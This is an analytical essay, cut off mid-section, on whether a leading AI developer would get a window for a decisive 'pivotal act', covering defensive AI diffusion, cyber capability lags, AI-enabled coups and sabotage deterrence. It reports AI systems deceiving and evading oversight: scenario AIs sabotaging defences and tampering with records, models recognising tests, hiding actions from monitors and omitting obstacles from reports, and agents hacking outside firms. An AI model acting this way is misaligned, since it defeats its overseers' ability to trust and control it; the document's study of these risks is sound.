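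In *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027*, Kokotajlo (2025) reposts the essay and answers it point by point. He agrees that a well-prepared defender with trustworthy AI could stop any particular attack, including a biological one. But he expects no such defender to exist by then, because the leading companies would have merged with their rivals or driven them out of business.

He also thinks a defender six months behind would probably lose, because the stronger AI could think of an attack the defender had missed, or sabotage the countermeasures. He would be more optimistic if several American companies stayed within three months of the frontier during the intelligence explosion. But at least one of them would need trustworthy AI, and he expects that making AI trustworthy would set a company back by more than three months.

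Davidson replied that a six-month delay seems tolerable, since both a takeover and the defences against it need physical infrastructure that takes years to build. The AI researcher Abram Demski argued that the best AIs would be designing the defences, so if they were working together, they could leave out or sabotage any defence that stood in their way. Davidson suggested that human experts could draw up their own list of promising defences and become suspicious if the AI missed an obvious one. Kokotajlo doubted that this would persuade enough people to act.

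The main question in the exchange is how many independent companies would remain close to the leader. The top American companies' current leads range from three to fifteen weeks, so most fall within Kokotajlo's three months. AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026) rewrites the scenario with two American rivals only one month behind OpenBrain. In this version, the US government arranges for OpenBrain's AI and a rival's AI to test each other, then shuts down OpenBrain's AI and transfers most of the company's computing power to the rival.

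A close rival therefore gives the government an alternative to the leader's AI. But OpenBrain's AI has already tampered with its own records, which makes the test results ambiguous, and has helped Chinese hackers steal a copy of it. It later offers its services to dozens of governments that have nothing comparable. Although the story doesn't show that any of this is likely, it does show that AI could be widespread in two or three countries while the rest of the world remained easy to win over.

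Kokotajlo also distinguishes between surviving an attack and winning a war. France might protect its power grid from hackers and still lose to an army of robots built in the United States and China. But if the leader's window lasts three months, a defence that holds that long could be enough to defeat the leader's plan. A leader that couldn't get into a French laboratory's computers would need another way to shut the laboratory down in that time.

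### From available AI to working defences

Software patching shows how general access to AI can become a defence. Suppose a hospital's computers run a program with 200 exploitable flaws, and an AI that anyone can use finds 190 of them. The developer has to write the fixes and check that they don't break anything else, and the hospital has to install them without interrupting its work. If the hospital has installed only 100 fixes when an attack comes, 100 flaws are still open. Fixes that have been released but not installed may even help the attacker, who can compare the old and new versions to see what the developer changed.

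AI becomes widely available fairly quickly. Anyone can download an open-weight model and run it on their own chips. Epoch AI found in May 2026 that the best of these models had trailed the best closed models by an average of four months since January. The average gap in scores was 8 points, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. *The Epoch Brief* (2026) notes that the lag had grown slightly from Epoch AI's October 2025 estimate of three months.

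The lag may be longer in the skills that matter for patching. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published by the UK's AI Security Institute in July 2026, found that two leading Chinese open models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well on cyber tasks as the best closed models from four to seven months earlier. For most of 2025, the lag had been six to ten months. In October 2026, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put GLM-5.3, the best open model on Epoch's cyber index, six to seven months behind.

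These estimates don't show a clear trend, partly because they use different tests. Interconnects adds that standard tests run models in a simple setup, without the coding tools that companies train them to use. The lag in practice could therefore be different. Like the leads between companies, these lags leave out unreleased models.

A lag of four to seven months suggests that defenders' AI would seldom be years behind the leader's, at least while progress stayed gradual, but it doesn't show whether defenders would have put that AI to use. The share of American firms using AI rose from 18% to 22% in the eight months to July 2026, according to figures from the same Census Bureau question in the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis's *Preparing workers for an uncertain AI future* (2026) and Alex Tabarrok's *AI and Employment* (2026). At that rate, the share would reach half in early 2031, though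 adoption could easily speed up.

The 22% is only a rough guide to how well firms can defend themselves. A firm that uses a chatbot to write advertisements may be no safer from hackers than before. The hospital could benefit from its software developer's use of AI even if it never used AI itself. A few large software suppliers could protect many customers this way, as long as the customers installed the updates.

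Someone also has to decide to build the defence. Yudkowsky asked, in a comment on Kokotajlo's post, why nobody had already built an AI to talk people out of delusions brought on by AI. He pointed out that even the Covid-19 pandemic didn't lead to massive investment in defences against the next disaster. If he is right, capable AI could be available for years and still leave the bar much lower than it could have been.

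### AI that the leader can withdraw

If the hospital's security depends on AI that runs on the leader's servers, the leader could cut off access on the day of an attack. The fixes already installed would keep working, but the hospital would lose its best tool for finding out how the attackers got in and stopping them. If the leader planned the attack in advance, it could also tell the AI to overlook some of the flaws.

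*AI 2027* includes a larger-scale case of this. In August 2027, the United States gives its closest intelligence allies limited access to OpenBrain's AI, but not the model itself. The allies are better equipped as a result, but they could lose that access within hours.

Open models avoid this problem, since nobody can withdraw a model from people who have already downloaded it. The hospital would, however, be using AI that was several months behind, and it would need enough chips to run it. According to Epoch AI, Luke Emberson and Jaime Sevilla estimated in May 2026 that demand for AI output was growing much faster than the computing capacity to supply it. During a worldwide attack, many defenders would need to run their AI at the same time, while the leader might control a large share of the world's chips.

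The strongest cyber tools are even harder for defenders to obtain. Anthropic and OpenAI gave only selected users access to the most powerful cyber capabilities of Claude Mythos and GPT-6 Astra. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reported that only a small group of testers would get Astra's full capabilities. These restrictions give some defenders a chance to find and fix flaws before most attackers have similar AI. But they also let two companies decide who is well defended, and even the selected defenders depend on the companies' permission.

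The head start may be short. In June 2026, Andrew Strait of AISI said open models might be only five to seven months behind, and *Cyber risks sharpen as open-source AI closes gap with frontier models* (Figueiredo, 2026) reported that they could soon match Mythos in cyber capabilities. If selected users need a year to fix the flaws they find, attackers with open models will find many of those flaws before they are fixed. AISI also warned, according to The Decoder, that cheap open models leave defenders less time to prepare for new kinds of attack.

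A government could reduce its dependence on any one company by buying AI for its forces from several. In the discussion of Buterin's essay, Lukas Finnveden thought governments might well want this. If one supplier became the leader and withdrew its AI, the others could fill some of the gap. Kokotajlo expected the US government to trust a single company instead, because using several would slow it down in a race with China.

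Withdrawing AI from customers would also be risky for the leader, because thousands of organisations would notice at once and rivals could take it as a sign that an attack was coming. A leader that wanted surprise would have to leave the AI running until the last moment, or tamper with it in a way customers couldn't detect.

### Attackers slightly ahead and far ahead

Suppose the hospital owns its AI and has installed all 190 fixes, leaving ten flaws that its AI couldn't find. An attacker with slightly better AI might find one of them or none, while an attacker with far better AI might find all ten. The hospital has removed 95% of its flaws, but this may make little difference to the second attacker, who may need only one.

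An attacker can also design an attack to get past a particular defence. One reader of Kokotajlo's post suggested that an AI could engineer a virus to get through the air filters that Buterin recommends. The attacker would have to understand the filters better than the people who installed them, which becomes more likely as the capability gap grows.

Because of this gap, defenders can also misjudge how safe they are. The Decoder describes tests in which British and American institutes had AI models try to exploit 41 known flaws in part of Google's Chrome browser. The leading American models averaged 76.2%, while Kimi K3, the strongest open model in the tests, couldn't complete the hardest levels. A defender relying on Kimi K3 might judge a flaw harmless and put off fixing it, even though the leader's AI could use it to take over the machine.

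A small weakening of each defence can completely change the leader's chances. Suppose a leader has to break into 20 laboratories and can try 20 separate ways into each. The table shows its chances of breaking into all 20 if every defence holds or fails independently of the others.

| Chance that each defence holds | Chance of getting into one laboratory | Chance of getting into all 20 |
|---|---|---|
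| 95% | 64% | 1 in 7,000 |
| 90% | 88% | 7% |
| 85% | 96% | 45% |
| 74% | 99.8% | 95% |

The plan is almost hopeless if defences hold 95% of the time, but it will probably succeed if they hold 74% of the time. A leader only slightly ahead of the defenders might be near the top of the table, and one far ahead might be near the bottom.

The independence assumption favours the defenders. If all 20 laboratories used the same software with the same weaknesses, an attack that worked against one would work against all, and the chance of getting into all 20 would be 64% even in the first row. AI could make defences more varied by writing different software for each laboratory, or more alike if everyone asked the same model to write their code.

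Some defences could hold even against a far stronger attacker, because being better at finding flaws doesn't help if a program has none that can be exploited. Buterin expects that developers will eventually use AI to find all the serious flaws in critical software before releasing it, or to prove mathematically that the software meets its specification.

Buterin admits that he is more optimistic than most experts. His evidence that error rates are falling is a trend line from a survey compiled by an AI research tool, which is weak evidence that serious flaws will end. He also accepts that if only an attacker had a superintelligent flaw-finder, they could do a lot of damage in the short term. A proof that software meets its specification can't protect against a mistake in the specification, and an attacker might instead trick an employee or target the hardware. Buterin wants manufacturers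 to make chips easier to verify because of the hardware risk, but replacing chips takes longer than updating software.

### Defences that create new targets

The hospital could patch faster by letting an AI agent install every update automatically. The agent would need administrator access to all the hospital's computers. The old flaws would disappear within hours instead of months, but an attacker who hijacked the agent would control every machine. The attacker might hijack the agent without finding an ordinary software flaw, for example by hiding instructions in a document that the agent reads.

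AI also makes software cheaper to write, so organisations will have more of it. Suppose the hospital starts with 200,000 lines of code and one exploitable flaw per thousand lines. AI reduces the rate tenfold, but the hospital expands its software to four million lines. It then has 400 flaws instead of 200. Buterin expects companies to use AI to expand their ordinary software in this way, but to keep the most critical components small and secure. An attacker would then look for a route through the ordinary software, so the critical components have to be well separated from it.

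The same AI can help both attackers and defenders. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* says that in 2025 AI models first completed cyber tasks requiring an expert's experience, whereas in 2023 they managed only apprentice-level tasks. Developers can use these skills to check their software before release, when attackers can't yet see it. But the hospital also has old programs that nobody checked this way. The attacker has the easier job there, because both sides have to find the flaws but the defender also has to repair them everywhere.

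Widespread AI might therefore favour attackers at first and defenders later, once organisations have replaced most of their old software. Early attacks could speed up this shift. In the British and American tests, Kimi K3's safeguards didn't stop it from helping with offensive cyber operations, so criminals could use such models to attack hospitals. Hospitals would then have a strong reason to install fixes they might otherwise have put off, and some of those fixes would also help against a much stronger attacker.

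Armies face a similar choice. An army that uses AI to coordinate its drones may respond to an attack much faster, but its enemies can then try to deceive or disable that AI. In *AI 2027*, the US president worries about whether it is safe to connect AI to military command networks. Refusing may leave his forces too slow, but agreeing could let an untrustworthy AI into the systems meant to stop it.

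### Why the length of the gradual phase matters

The hospital can install an update overnight, but it may keep a scanner or a control system for a decade. If it replaces an eighth of its equipment each year with machines designed to withstand AI-assisted attacks, a quarter will be secure after two years and three quarters after six. The remaining quarter could still give an attacker a way in, so the last years of replacement may improve security more than the first.

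*AI 2027* leaves little time for AI to spread during the gradual phase. Its first AI agents, which are unreliable, appear in mid-2025, and AI outperforms every human AI researcher by September 2027. Buterin says his arguments become stronger if powerful AI takes longer to arrive, and Kokotajlo agrees that a longer wait would leave more room for defensive technology. A gradual phase of ten years would also give governments time to set standards and test their defences against real attacks.

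But extra time doesn't automatically raise the bar, because ministries and armies could also spend it becoming more dependent on one company's AI. A long gradual phase helps defenders most if they use it to replace weak systems and keep control of the AI they rely on.

How evenly AI spreads also matters. A bank with thousands of engineers may use AI to secure its systems within a year, while a small town's water company may still be using its old control system ten years later. A leader that wanted to shut down a few AI laboratories could find all of them as well secured as the bank, but cutting off citizens' water to pressure their government would be much easier.

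### How an acceleration can clear a higher bar

The diffusion argument works best while every AI grows exponentially, because their relative power then stays the same, as Buterin told 80,000 Hours. Once the late acceleration widens the capability gap, defenders may quickly fall behind.

Defences that don't improve are even easier for a fast-moving leader to overcome. Suppose the spread of AI means that the leader needs 1,000 times as much effective compute to act decisively as it would need against today's world. At the recent rate of tenfold a year, the leader would take three years to gain that much. In the earlier example, where the acceleration adds half an order of magnitude a month, it would take six months. If the same total gain arrived in four months instead of twelve, it would take two.

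A higher bar can delay the window without shortening it, if the bar then stays fixed. If a rival follows the leader's path three months behind, it reaches the bar three months after the leader, whether the bar is high or low. The window therefore lasts three months either way, unless the rival can block the action sooner. The delay gives everyone more time to notice the acceleration. If software stops improving after a hundredfold gain, the leader won't reach a bar that needs a thousandfold gain until it has more or better chips.

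In reality, the bar would rise during the acceleration as defenders adopted newer AI. How quickly it rose would depend on how far open models lagged behind the leader and how long organisations took to put them to use. The next table assumes that open models follow the leader's path four months later. It also assumes that the leader's effective compute grows tenfold a year before the acceleration and about 3.2-fold a month once it begins.

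| Time from a model's release to its use in defences | Leader's advantage over the AI in those defences when the acceleration begins | Leader's advantage six months later |
|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 2.6-fold | 320-fold |
| 6 months | 7-fold | 2,200-fold |
| 12 months | 22-fold | 6,800-fold |

In the last two rows, defenders are still using pre-acceleration AI six months after the acceleration began. Defenders who need only a month do much better, but the leader's advantage over them still grows more than a hundredfold. The four-month lag that looks reassuring today amounts to about a twofold difference in effective compute at the recent pace, and a hundredfold difference during this acceleration.

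Open models may also fall further behind than the assumed four months, since the leader could stop distillation by keeping its best AI private, and the developers of open models might stop releasing their models.

The table measures differences in AI, which don't translate directly into the chance of a successful attack. A 6,800-fold advantage might be overwhelming against software with ten hidden flaws but help very little if there were none. If a rival kept its AI in a data centre with no outside connections, the leader might need to bribe someone who worked there or send soldiers, and better software would help with only part of either job.

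## What the leader would need in order to act

A leader could have far better AI than anyone else and still fail to act before the window closes. To act in time, it would need a prepared action that it could complete in the time available, AI it can trust to carry the action out, the authority to order it, and enough certainty to give the order soon enough. The sixth premise is that the leader would have all four at once.

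The leader has only a few weeks to meet all of these requirements, so time spent on one leaves less for the others. Suppose a leader is 13 weeks ahead of its closest rival when it finishes training an AI that could shut down every other dangerous project. The leader tests the AI for six weeks and then needs eight weeks to carry out the action. That makes 14 weeks, so the rival catches up a week before the leader finishes. The table below shows the effect of changing one number at a time, assuming that the window lasts exactly as long as the lead.

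| Change | Lead | Testing | Execution | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 13 weeks | 6 weeks | 8 weeks | 1 week late |
| Longer lead | 17 weeks | 6 weeks | 8 weeks | 3 weeks to spare |
| Shorter lead | 7 weeks | 6 weeks | 8 weeks | 7 weeks late |
| Less testing | 13 weeks | 2 weeks | 8 weeks | 3 weeks to spare |
| More testing | 13 weeks | 13 weeks | 8 weeks | 8 weeks late |
| Faster action | 13 weeks | 6 weeks | 4 weeks | 3 weeks to spare |
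| Slower action | 13 weeks | 6 weeks | 12 weeks | 5 weeks late |

Leading models have typically stayed on top for seven weeks. A leader that was seven months ahead, about the average American lead over China, would have 16 weeks to spare.

Testing time is the easiest of the three numbers for the leader to change. The leader can't control how long rivals need to catch up, and the speed of the action depends partly on foreign networks and slow officials. A leader running out of time would probably cut the testing.

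### A plan that fits the time

The leader can save time by starting some of the work, such as finding out where rivals keep their chips, during the testing. If people can do four of the eight weeks' work then, the whole plan takes ten weeks instead of 14. But rivals that noticed the preparations might hide their projects or strike first.

A team that starts planning a year ahead has to guess what an AI that doesn't exist yet will be able to do and how other governments will react. If it guesses wrong, it has to plan again during the window. The leader would have met the planning requirement if it had timed every step in an exercise, kept an up-to-date list of the projects to stop, and worked out how to call the action off halfway, though it could still only guess how its targets would respond.

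### AI that the leader can trust

The window depends on the leader's newest AI, which nobody has used for long. The leader knows its older AI better, but rivals are closer to matching it. In the steady 12-month acceleration from earlier sections, software improves about fivefold in six weeks. A leader three months ahead begins with a 32-fold advantage. If testing takes six weeks and the rival is accelerating too, the AI that the leader has just finished testing is only six or seven times as good as the rival's newest. Eight weeks later, the rival's newest is slightly better than that tested AI. The leader could switch to its latest version, but it wouldn't have tested it.

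Even the tests before an ordinary release can uncover serious problems. OpenAI cancelled the October 2026 release of GPT-6.1 Astra after the model failed safety and alignment tests, including on honesty, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *OpenAI cancels October launch of GPT-6.1 Astra after failed safety tests*. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reports that the company said the model wasn't good enough at staying within its authorised scope or at telling users what it had done. Both faults would be far more dangerous in a decisive action. An AI ordered to disable a few data centres might also break into a military network and start a war. If it misreported its progress, the leader might not find out in time to stop it.

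OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November, about seven weeks after it shelved GPT-6.1, but the new model still raised doubts. OpenAI's report, quoted by thezvi in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, says that compared with GPT-6 Astra, it showed more signs of recognising when it was being tested, was more likely to leave known obstacles out of its reports, and in some tests was better at evading the monitoring of its written reasoning. An AI that recognises tests might behave well throughout them, however long they last.

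A decisive action might also require the leader to remove safeguards it now relies on. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) explains that the company can't yet fully rely on its models' alignment, so it trains frontier models without live internet access and monitors what they do. An AI that attacked rival projects over the internet would need that access, and it might work too fast for people to follow, which would leave the leader heavily dependent on its monitoring. In a pilot review earlier in 2026, METR and Redwood Research found a flaw in OpenAI's internal systems that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI said it had patched all the flaws affecting its production safeguards, but the reviewers had not verified the fixes, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

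The best evidence that the AI can be trusted would be months of real work in which it had similar access and stayed within its instructions, along with checks by outsiders who could see everything. A three-month window is too short to build that record. Outside checks could start earlier, and Anthropic and OpenAI have both promised independent evaluators nearly the same access as employees. But thezvi, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thinks the evaluators aren't getting all the access they were promised, partly because the companies have trade secrets to protect.

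### How companies behaved in 2026

No company has yet had to decide whether to take decisive action, but in 2026 the leading companies repeatedly had to choose between speed and safety. Heath (2026) reports in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* that OpenAI paused frontier training and moved resources to safety after its agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face in July.

Anthropic then paused some of its higher-risk reinforcement learning, in which AI practises tasks and earns rewards for success. Its own agents had taken unauthorised actions on the internet (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic follows OpenAI in pausing some AI training following rogue agent hacks*). The company had earlier said it wouldn't need to pause if its guardrails were followed (Mills and Sabin, 2026, *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions*).

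In September, a research model at OpenAI gained limited internet access, and the company stopped training its most capable models until 1 October. NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026) reports that OpenAI later said the pause had a "real competitive cost" and that it was making major safety decisions without knowing whether rivals had similar standards.

In November, Anthropic announced a longer delay, postponing the first and largest stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, to January, to improve the model's alignment and better protect its weights. In the announcement, which StanislavKrym (2026) quotes in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, Amodei calls six weeks very substantial when American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

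Anthropic will also wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to make future models more capable. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei proposes a law that would initially make every frontier company wait perhaps 60 to 90 days. UNN's *Anthropic took a "pause" and postponed training a new AI model* (2026) attributes Anthropic's shorter wait to pressure from investors and competitors.

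How much of its lead a company gives up depends on what it stops doing. Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project modelled these measures in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026). The table gives his median estimates, which are very uncertain.

| Measure | Estimated delay |
|---|---|
| Postponing one pretraining run by six weeks | 2 to 3 days until dangerous capabilities |
| 14-day wait throughout takeoff | 2 weeks until AI does all AI research, 4 weeks until it can do nearly all white-collar work |
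| 60-to-90-day wait from January 2027 | 2 months and 3.5 to 5 months, for the same two milestones |

The six-week postponement has a small effect because the rest of Anthropic's research continues. The longest wait could use up a three-month lead if no one else waited.

It is hard to tell how much Anthropic has given up. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* points out that only the company's own documents show when it had planned to start the postponed training run. Anthropic also kept releasing products throughout the autumn. But the same critic relays Amodei's claim that Anthropic probably lost much of a several-month lead by holding back Mythos from February to June. Amodei presents the new measures as experiments, not permanent commitments, according to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*.

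These cases show that companies sometimes accept delays of weeks or months for safety. A leader that did the same during the acceleration could easily miss its window. But the companies in 2026 were risking mainly revenue and position. A leader would have a much stronger reason to skip the tests if it believed that a rival would build catastrophic AI within weeks.

### Who could give the order

A chief executive can tell staff to train a model or hold one back, usually with some oversight. OpenAI requires a safety review before a model moves from research to use by employees, and another before it goes to customers. An internal safety group may review these decisions, and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board may oversee them.

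None of these people could make it legal to break into another company's computers, let alone a foreign government's. A chief executive who gave the order anyway would need the engineers who control the AI to cooperate. Some might refuse, and one leak could warn the targets.

A government could make the action legal at home, though that would matter little to the country under attack. It would first need control of the AI, which it might get by contracting with the company, putting officials in charge of the project, ordering the company to hand over the model, or nationalising the company. The government could agree a contract quickly if the company was willing. Nationalisation might lead to court cases and resignations just when the project most needed its staff.

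Amodei's proposed law would let the government block the training or internal use of a dangerous model, as well as its release. That would involve officials before the window opened, but the power to block a model wouldn't let them direct the company's work. He also wants a defined administrative process to prevent arbitrary or secret decisions, and following it would take time.

In the 14-week example, a government that needed four weeks to approve the action wouldn't delay it further if it deliberated while the company tested the AI. If officials insisted on seeing the test results first, the plan would take 18 weeks and finish five weeks too late. The leader would meet the requirement if a law or written order already specified who could start the action and who could veto it, and if those people had practised making the decision with experts who understood the AI.

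### Using the window to seize power

A group that could shut down every rival AI project might also be able to overthrow its own government. *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) examines what could happen when AI surpasses top human experts in skills such as cyber offence, weapons development and strategic planning. The report considers leaders of AI projects, heads of state and military officials most likely to attempt a coup. Forethought's summary of the report, also titled *AI-enabled coups*, warns that a coup could happen even in established democracies.

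Coup leaders normally need soldiers and officials, who may refuse to take part. A workforce of AIs loyal only to the leader could replace them. This loyalty could also be secret. For example, an engineer might train an AI to serve him while it appeared to serve the army that bought it. A few senior people could also keep the most powerful capabilities to themselves and use them to gain more and more power until they can stage a coup.

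A decisive action would be quickest if a few people planned it in secret and had exclusive use of AI that obeyed them without question. Davidson and colleagues, however, recommend that AI projects enforce rules against misuse, audit their systems for secret loyalties, and share frontier AI with several other parties. They also recommend that governments buy AI for critical systems from several independent suppliers. These safeguards would take time, and sharing the AI could shrink the lead that made the action possible.

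The leader's own tests of its AI would not protect anyone else from the leader. Suppose a president and ten advisers order an operation against foreign laboratories, and their AI follows every instruction. Afterwards, they say they will keep sole control of the AI until the emergency is over. If the same AI also runs the government's security, there may be nobody left who can make them give it up.

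An AI that was only pretending to be loyal might benefit from a coup attempt too. The plotters couldn't ask many people to check the AI, because most people would oppose the plot. They would have to give it a lot of power with very little supervision.

OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* argues that competition helps prevent a concentration of power. Decisive action would end much of the competition in advanced AI, at least for a while. A leader with good intentions would therefore need to commit beforehand to sharing or giving up its power, in a way that other people could enforce.

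### Deciding before the window closes

The leader also has to judge whether the acceleration is real and how far behind its rivals are. Every week it spends improving these estimates leaves one week less to test its AI or carry out the action.

A simple model shows how the leader might weigh speed against trust. Suppose its lead is between 7 and 19 weeks, with every length equally likely, and the action takes eight weeks. The AI has a 20% chance of being untrustworthy, in which case using it would cause a disaster. Every three weeks of testing halves the chance that an untrustworthy AI is still undetected. In the last column, half of all untrustworthy AIs would recognise the tests and always pass. If the tests expose a problem, the leader doesn't act.

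| Weeks of testing | Chance of success | Chance of disaster | Chance of disaster if half can fool the tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 73% | 20% | 20% |
| 2 | 60% | 13% | 16% |
| 6 | 33% | 5% | 13% |
| 10 | 7% | 2% | 11% |

Success and disaster are both most likely if the leader does no testing. If every untrustworthy AI is detectable and the leader thinks disaster would be twice as bad as success would be good, it should test for a week or two. If it thinks disaster would be four times as bad, it should test for four or five weeks.

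But if half of the untrustworthy AIs can fool the tests, the second leader does better not to act, however long it tests, because testing uses up its lead without removing enough of the risk. Better tests would help it much more than longer ones.

All these percentages are invented, and a real leader wouldn't know its own. But it could decide in advance how large a gap it needed, which test results would be good enough, and on what date it would give up. The best sign that it had met this requirement would be that it had set these thresholds and had evidence that it could check itself against them quickly enough. Without them, the people in charge might keep asking for one more test until the window had closed, or persuade themselves that a bad result didn't matter.

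### Spending the lead on caution

The leader could use its lead to slow down and make its own AI safer, which would require no attack on anyone and give other countries no reason to retaliate. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) argues that even an extra year or two before AI reaches critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk, if developers used the time for alignment research. He thinks a slowdown made little sense in 2023, because the models of the time were too weak for researchers to learn much about these dangers from them.

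Anthropic has used part of its recent delay to move dozens of technical staff to alignment, security and related work, with more than 100 others to follow, and to fix over 18,000 security problems in its internal systems. Amodei still rejects a complete pause, partly because he doesn't want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first. He says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that safe AI was impossible, though thezvi sees no explanation of how the company would find that out.

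A lead gives the leader only limited time for caution. A leader that is 13 weeks ahead can stop for 13 weeks before its rival draws level. If it works at half speed instead, the rival needs 26 weeks to catch up, but the leader does only 13 weeks' worth of work in that time, so it still gains just 13 extra weeks. Amodei says American companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. Even if they all slowed down together, they would at best gain one year, the low end of the year or two he hopes for.

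Lifland thinks that making the risk very small would take many years, far longer than the American lead. The companies hope to change this by using AI to speed up safety research, but he doubts that would work. Still, research requires less trust in the AI than a decisive action would. If an AI proposes a way to detect deception in other models, people can check the method before relying on it, but they can't undo an attack. The number of people who can check such work might then limit how much the leader could achieve in 13 weeks.

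Caution also leaves rivals free to continue. If a careless rival catches up after three months, the leader may have made its own AI safe without preventing the catastrophe it feared. Amodei expects other companies to adopt safety methods once someone publishes them, which would reduce this danger if the methods were cheap and rivals wanted to use them.

The leader can't do safety research for long without losing the option of decisive action. In the original example, it could do five weeks of safety research and still have the eight weeks it needs for a decisive action, but after a sixth week it would have too little time left.

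## One decisive act or a joint process

A leader has to decide before the acceleration whether to act alone. Preparing a decisive action takes months, and so does negotiating limits that would make it unnecessary. Both have to start before anyone knows whether a window will open. A rival that discovers plans for a decisive action is unlikely to trust the leader in negotiations.

### The dispute over pivotal acts

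In *AGI Ruin* (2022), Yudkowsky argued that somebody has to carry out a pivotal act. The world is full of chips and AI algorithms keep improving, so building a catastrophic AI takes less computing power every year. If the strongest companies and states all held back, they would only gain time until some weaker group could build one. A company that built a safe AI would solve the problem only if it used the AI to stop everyone else from building a catastrophic one.

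Yudkowsky's stock example was an AI that burns all the world's GPUs, the chips used to train AI. He meant this as a rough measure of how powerful the AI would have to be, not as a proposal. He also doubted that an easier act exists, because an AI weak enough to be harmless would probably be too weak to stop every other project. If a weak AI could do this, people could probably do it already.

Critch criticised this approach in two posts the same year. In the first, he argued that a company does harm just by planning a pivotal act. Suppose a company intends to use its first very capable AI to shut down every competitor. Competitors that find out have a reason to hurry, hide their work or attack first. The company's staff know that its leaders are willing to impose their will on the world, and may wonder who will be in charge afterwards. The company also has a reason to cut its safety tests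 short, because the plan works only if it finishes first.

Later in 2022, Critch agreed in *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes* that humanity should change course to become safer, but he objected to relying on a single person, institution or AI system for the whole change. Involving many people and institutions requires more coordination, but he thought it might be more feasible and carry less extreme risks.

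In the comments on *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes*, Yudkowsky replied that a joint process may sound less frightening only because its supporters describe it vaguely. He had said "burn all GPUs" to be frank about how frightening decisive acts are. If the process ended with AI-controlled drones enforcing a worldwide ban, he argued, somebody would still have to control the drones, and the result might be a world dictatorship. He wouldn't judge whether a joint process was safer until someone described one in detail.

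Much of the disagreement is about how likely catastrophe is without a pivotal act. Suppose an act has a 30% chance of success and ends in catastrophe if it fails. Someone who thinks humanity has a 10% chance of surviving without it should support it, while someone who thinks the chance is 60% should oppose it.

Some defenders of pivotal acts think Critch could promote joint processes without making pivotal acts harder to discuss. They argue that if joint processes fail, people will need to have thought about the alternatives. But if Critch is right, discussing pivotal acts also does some harm, because rivals can follow the discussion. Another objection to looking for pivotal acts is that it makes people concentrate on sudden, powerful moves and overlook gradual ones.

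A leader might also provoke its rivals without planning any such act. In the second of his pacing essays, Amodei says that Anthropic isn't rushing to build safe AI before others build unsafe AI. He wants Anthropic's example to push competitors towards safer practices, and he thinks this works best if the company is in the lead. He concedes that being ahead also speeds up the field. Competitors can't easily check what a leader intends, so they may respond to its lead much as they would if it were planning a decisive act.

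### How expecting a window can close it

Suppose a leader would have a 13-week window if nobody else expected one. Its closest rival has read the same forecasts and spends the year before the acceleration placing spies and finding weak points in the leader's power supply. The rival can then block a decisive action ten weeks earlier than it could by catching up. That leaves the leader three weeks, but the action takes eight. If the rival had been sure no window would open, it might not have prepared.

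In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang propose that states deliberately use the threat of sabotage. They call this "mutual assured AI malfunction", by analogy with mutual assured destruction. If one state makes a bid for AI dominance, others have a reason to stop it whether it would succeed or fail, because a state that kept control of a superintelligence might dominate them, and one that lost control might endanger everyone. Rivals would therefore sabotage the project, and a state that expects this has little reason to start.

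Sabotage could begin with spying and covert tampering with training runs. If that failed, rivals could launch open cyberattacks on the data centres' cooling systems or power plants, and finally bomb the data centres. Hendrycks and colleagues think that large AI projects are easy enough to disrupt that something like this balance already exists. To keep it stable, they want states to make clear how they would respond to each provocation, build data centres far from cities, and allow inspections that could show nobody is making a secret bid.

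Rivals can respond only to progress they can see. Satellites can find a large data centre, but they could miss a software intelligence explosion because it needs no new buildings. Even with access to Anthropic's internal data, METR couldn't be sure what had caused the roughly twofold acceleration it estimated there. A well-placed spy might learn more, or might mistakenly report a routine training run as a bid for dominance and start a conflict.

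Rivals might also respond too late. Suppose a rival needs two months to be convinced, one month to decide and one month to carry out the sabotage, and the leader needs a thousandfold improvement in its software before it can act decisively. In the steady 12-month acceleration from earlier sections, the leader reaches that point in six months, so the sabotage comes two months before it. If the same total progress takes only four months, the leader reaches it in two, and the sabotage comes two months too late. To act in time, the rival would have to hide its malicious software in the leader's systems beforehand, or attack on much weaker evidence.

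Late sabotage would also achieve less. Once software is a thousand times as efficient, the leader could continue important work on a small fraction of its chips if it had kept a copy of the AI elsewhere.

The leader may well doubt the threat too, since bombing a data centre in a country with nuclear weapons could start a war. Suppose the rival regards domination by the leader as a loss of 100, and an attack has a 50% chance of preventing it. Attacking then reduces the rival's expected loss by 5 if the leader's bid has a 10% chance of success, and by 35 if it has a 70% chance. If the expected loss from retaliation is 20, attacking is worthwhile only when the bid has more than a 40% chance of success. Covert sabotage is less likely to bring retaliation, so a rival could credibly threaten it earlier, but it would probably delay the leader less.

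The threat is therefore most believable when rivals are fairly sure that a window is about to open, but by then they may have very little time to carry it out.

### When racing pays better than agreeing

Suppose two rivals, A and B, must each choose between racing for the window and keeping to agreed limits on automated AI research. Neither knows whether a window exists. The payoffs below are assumptions, and higher numbers are better.

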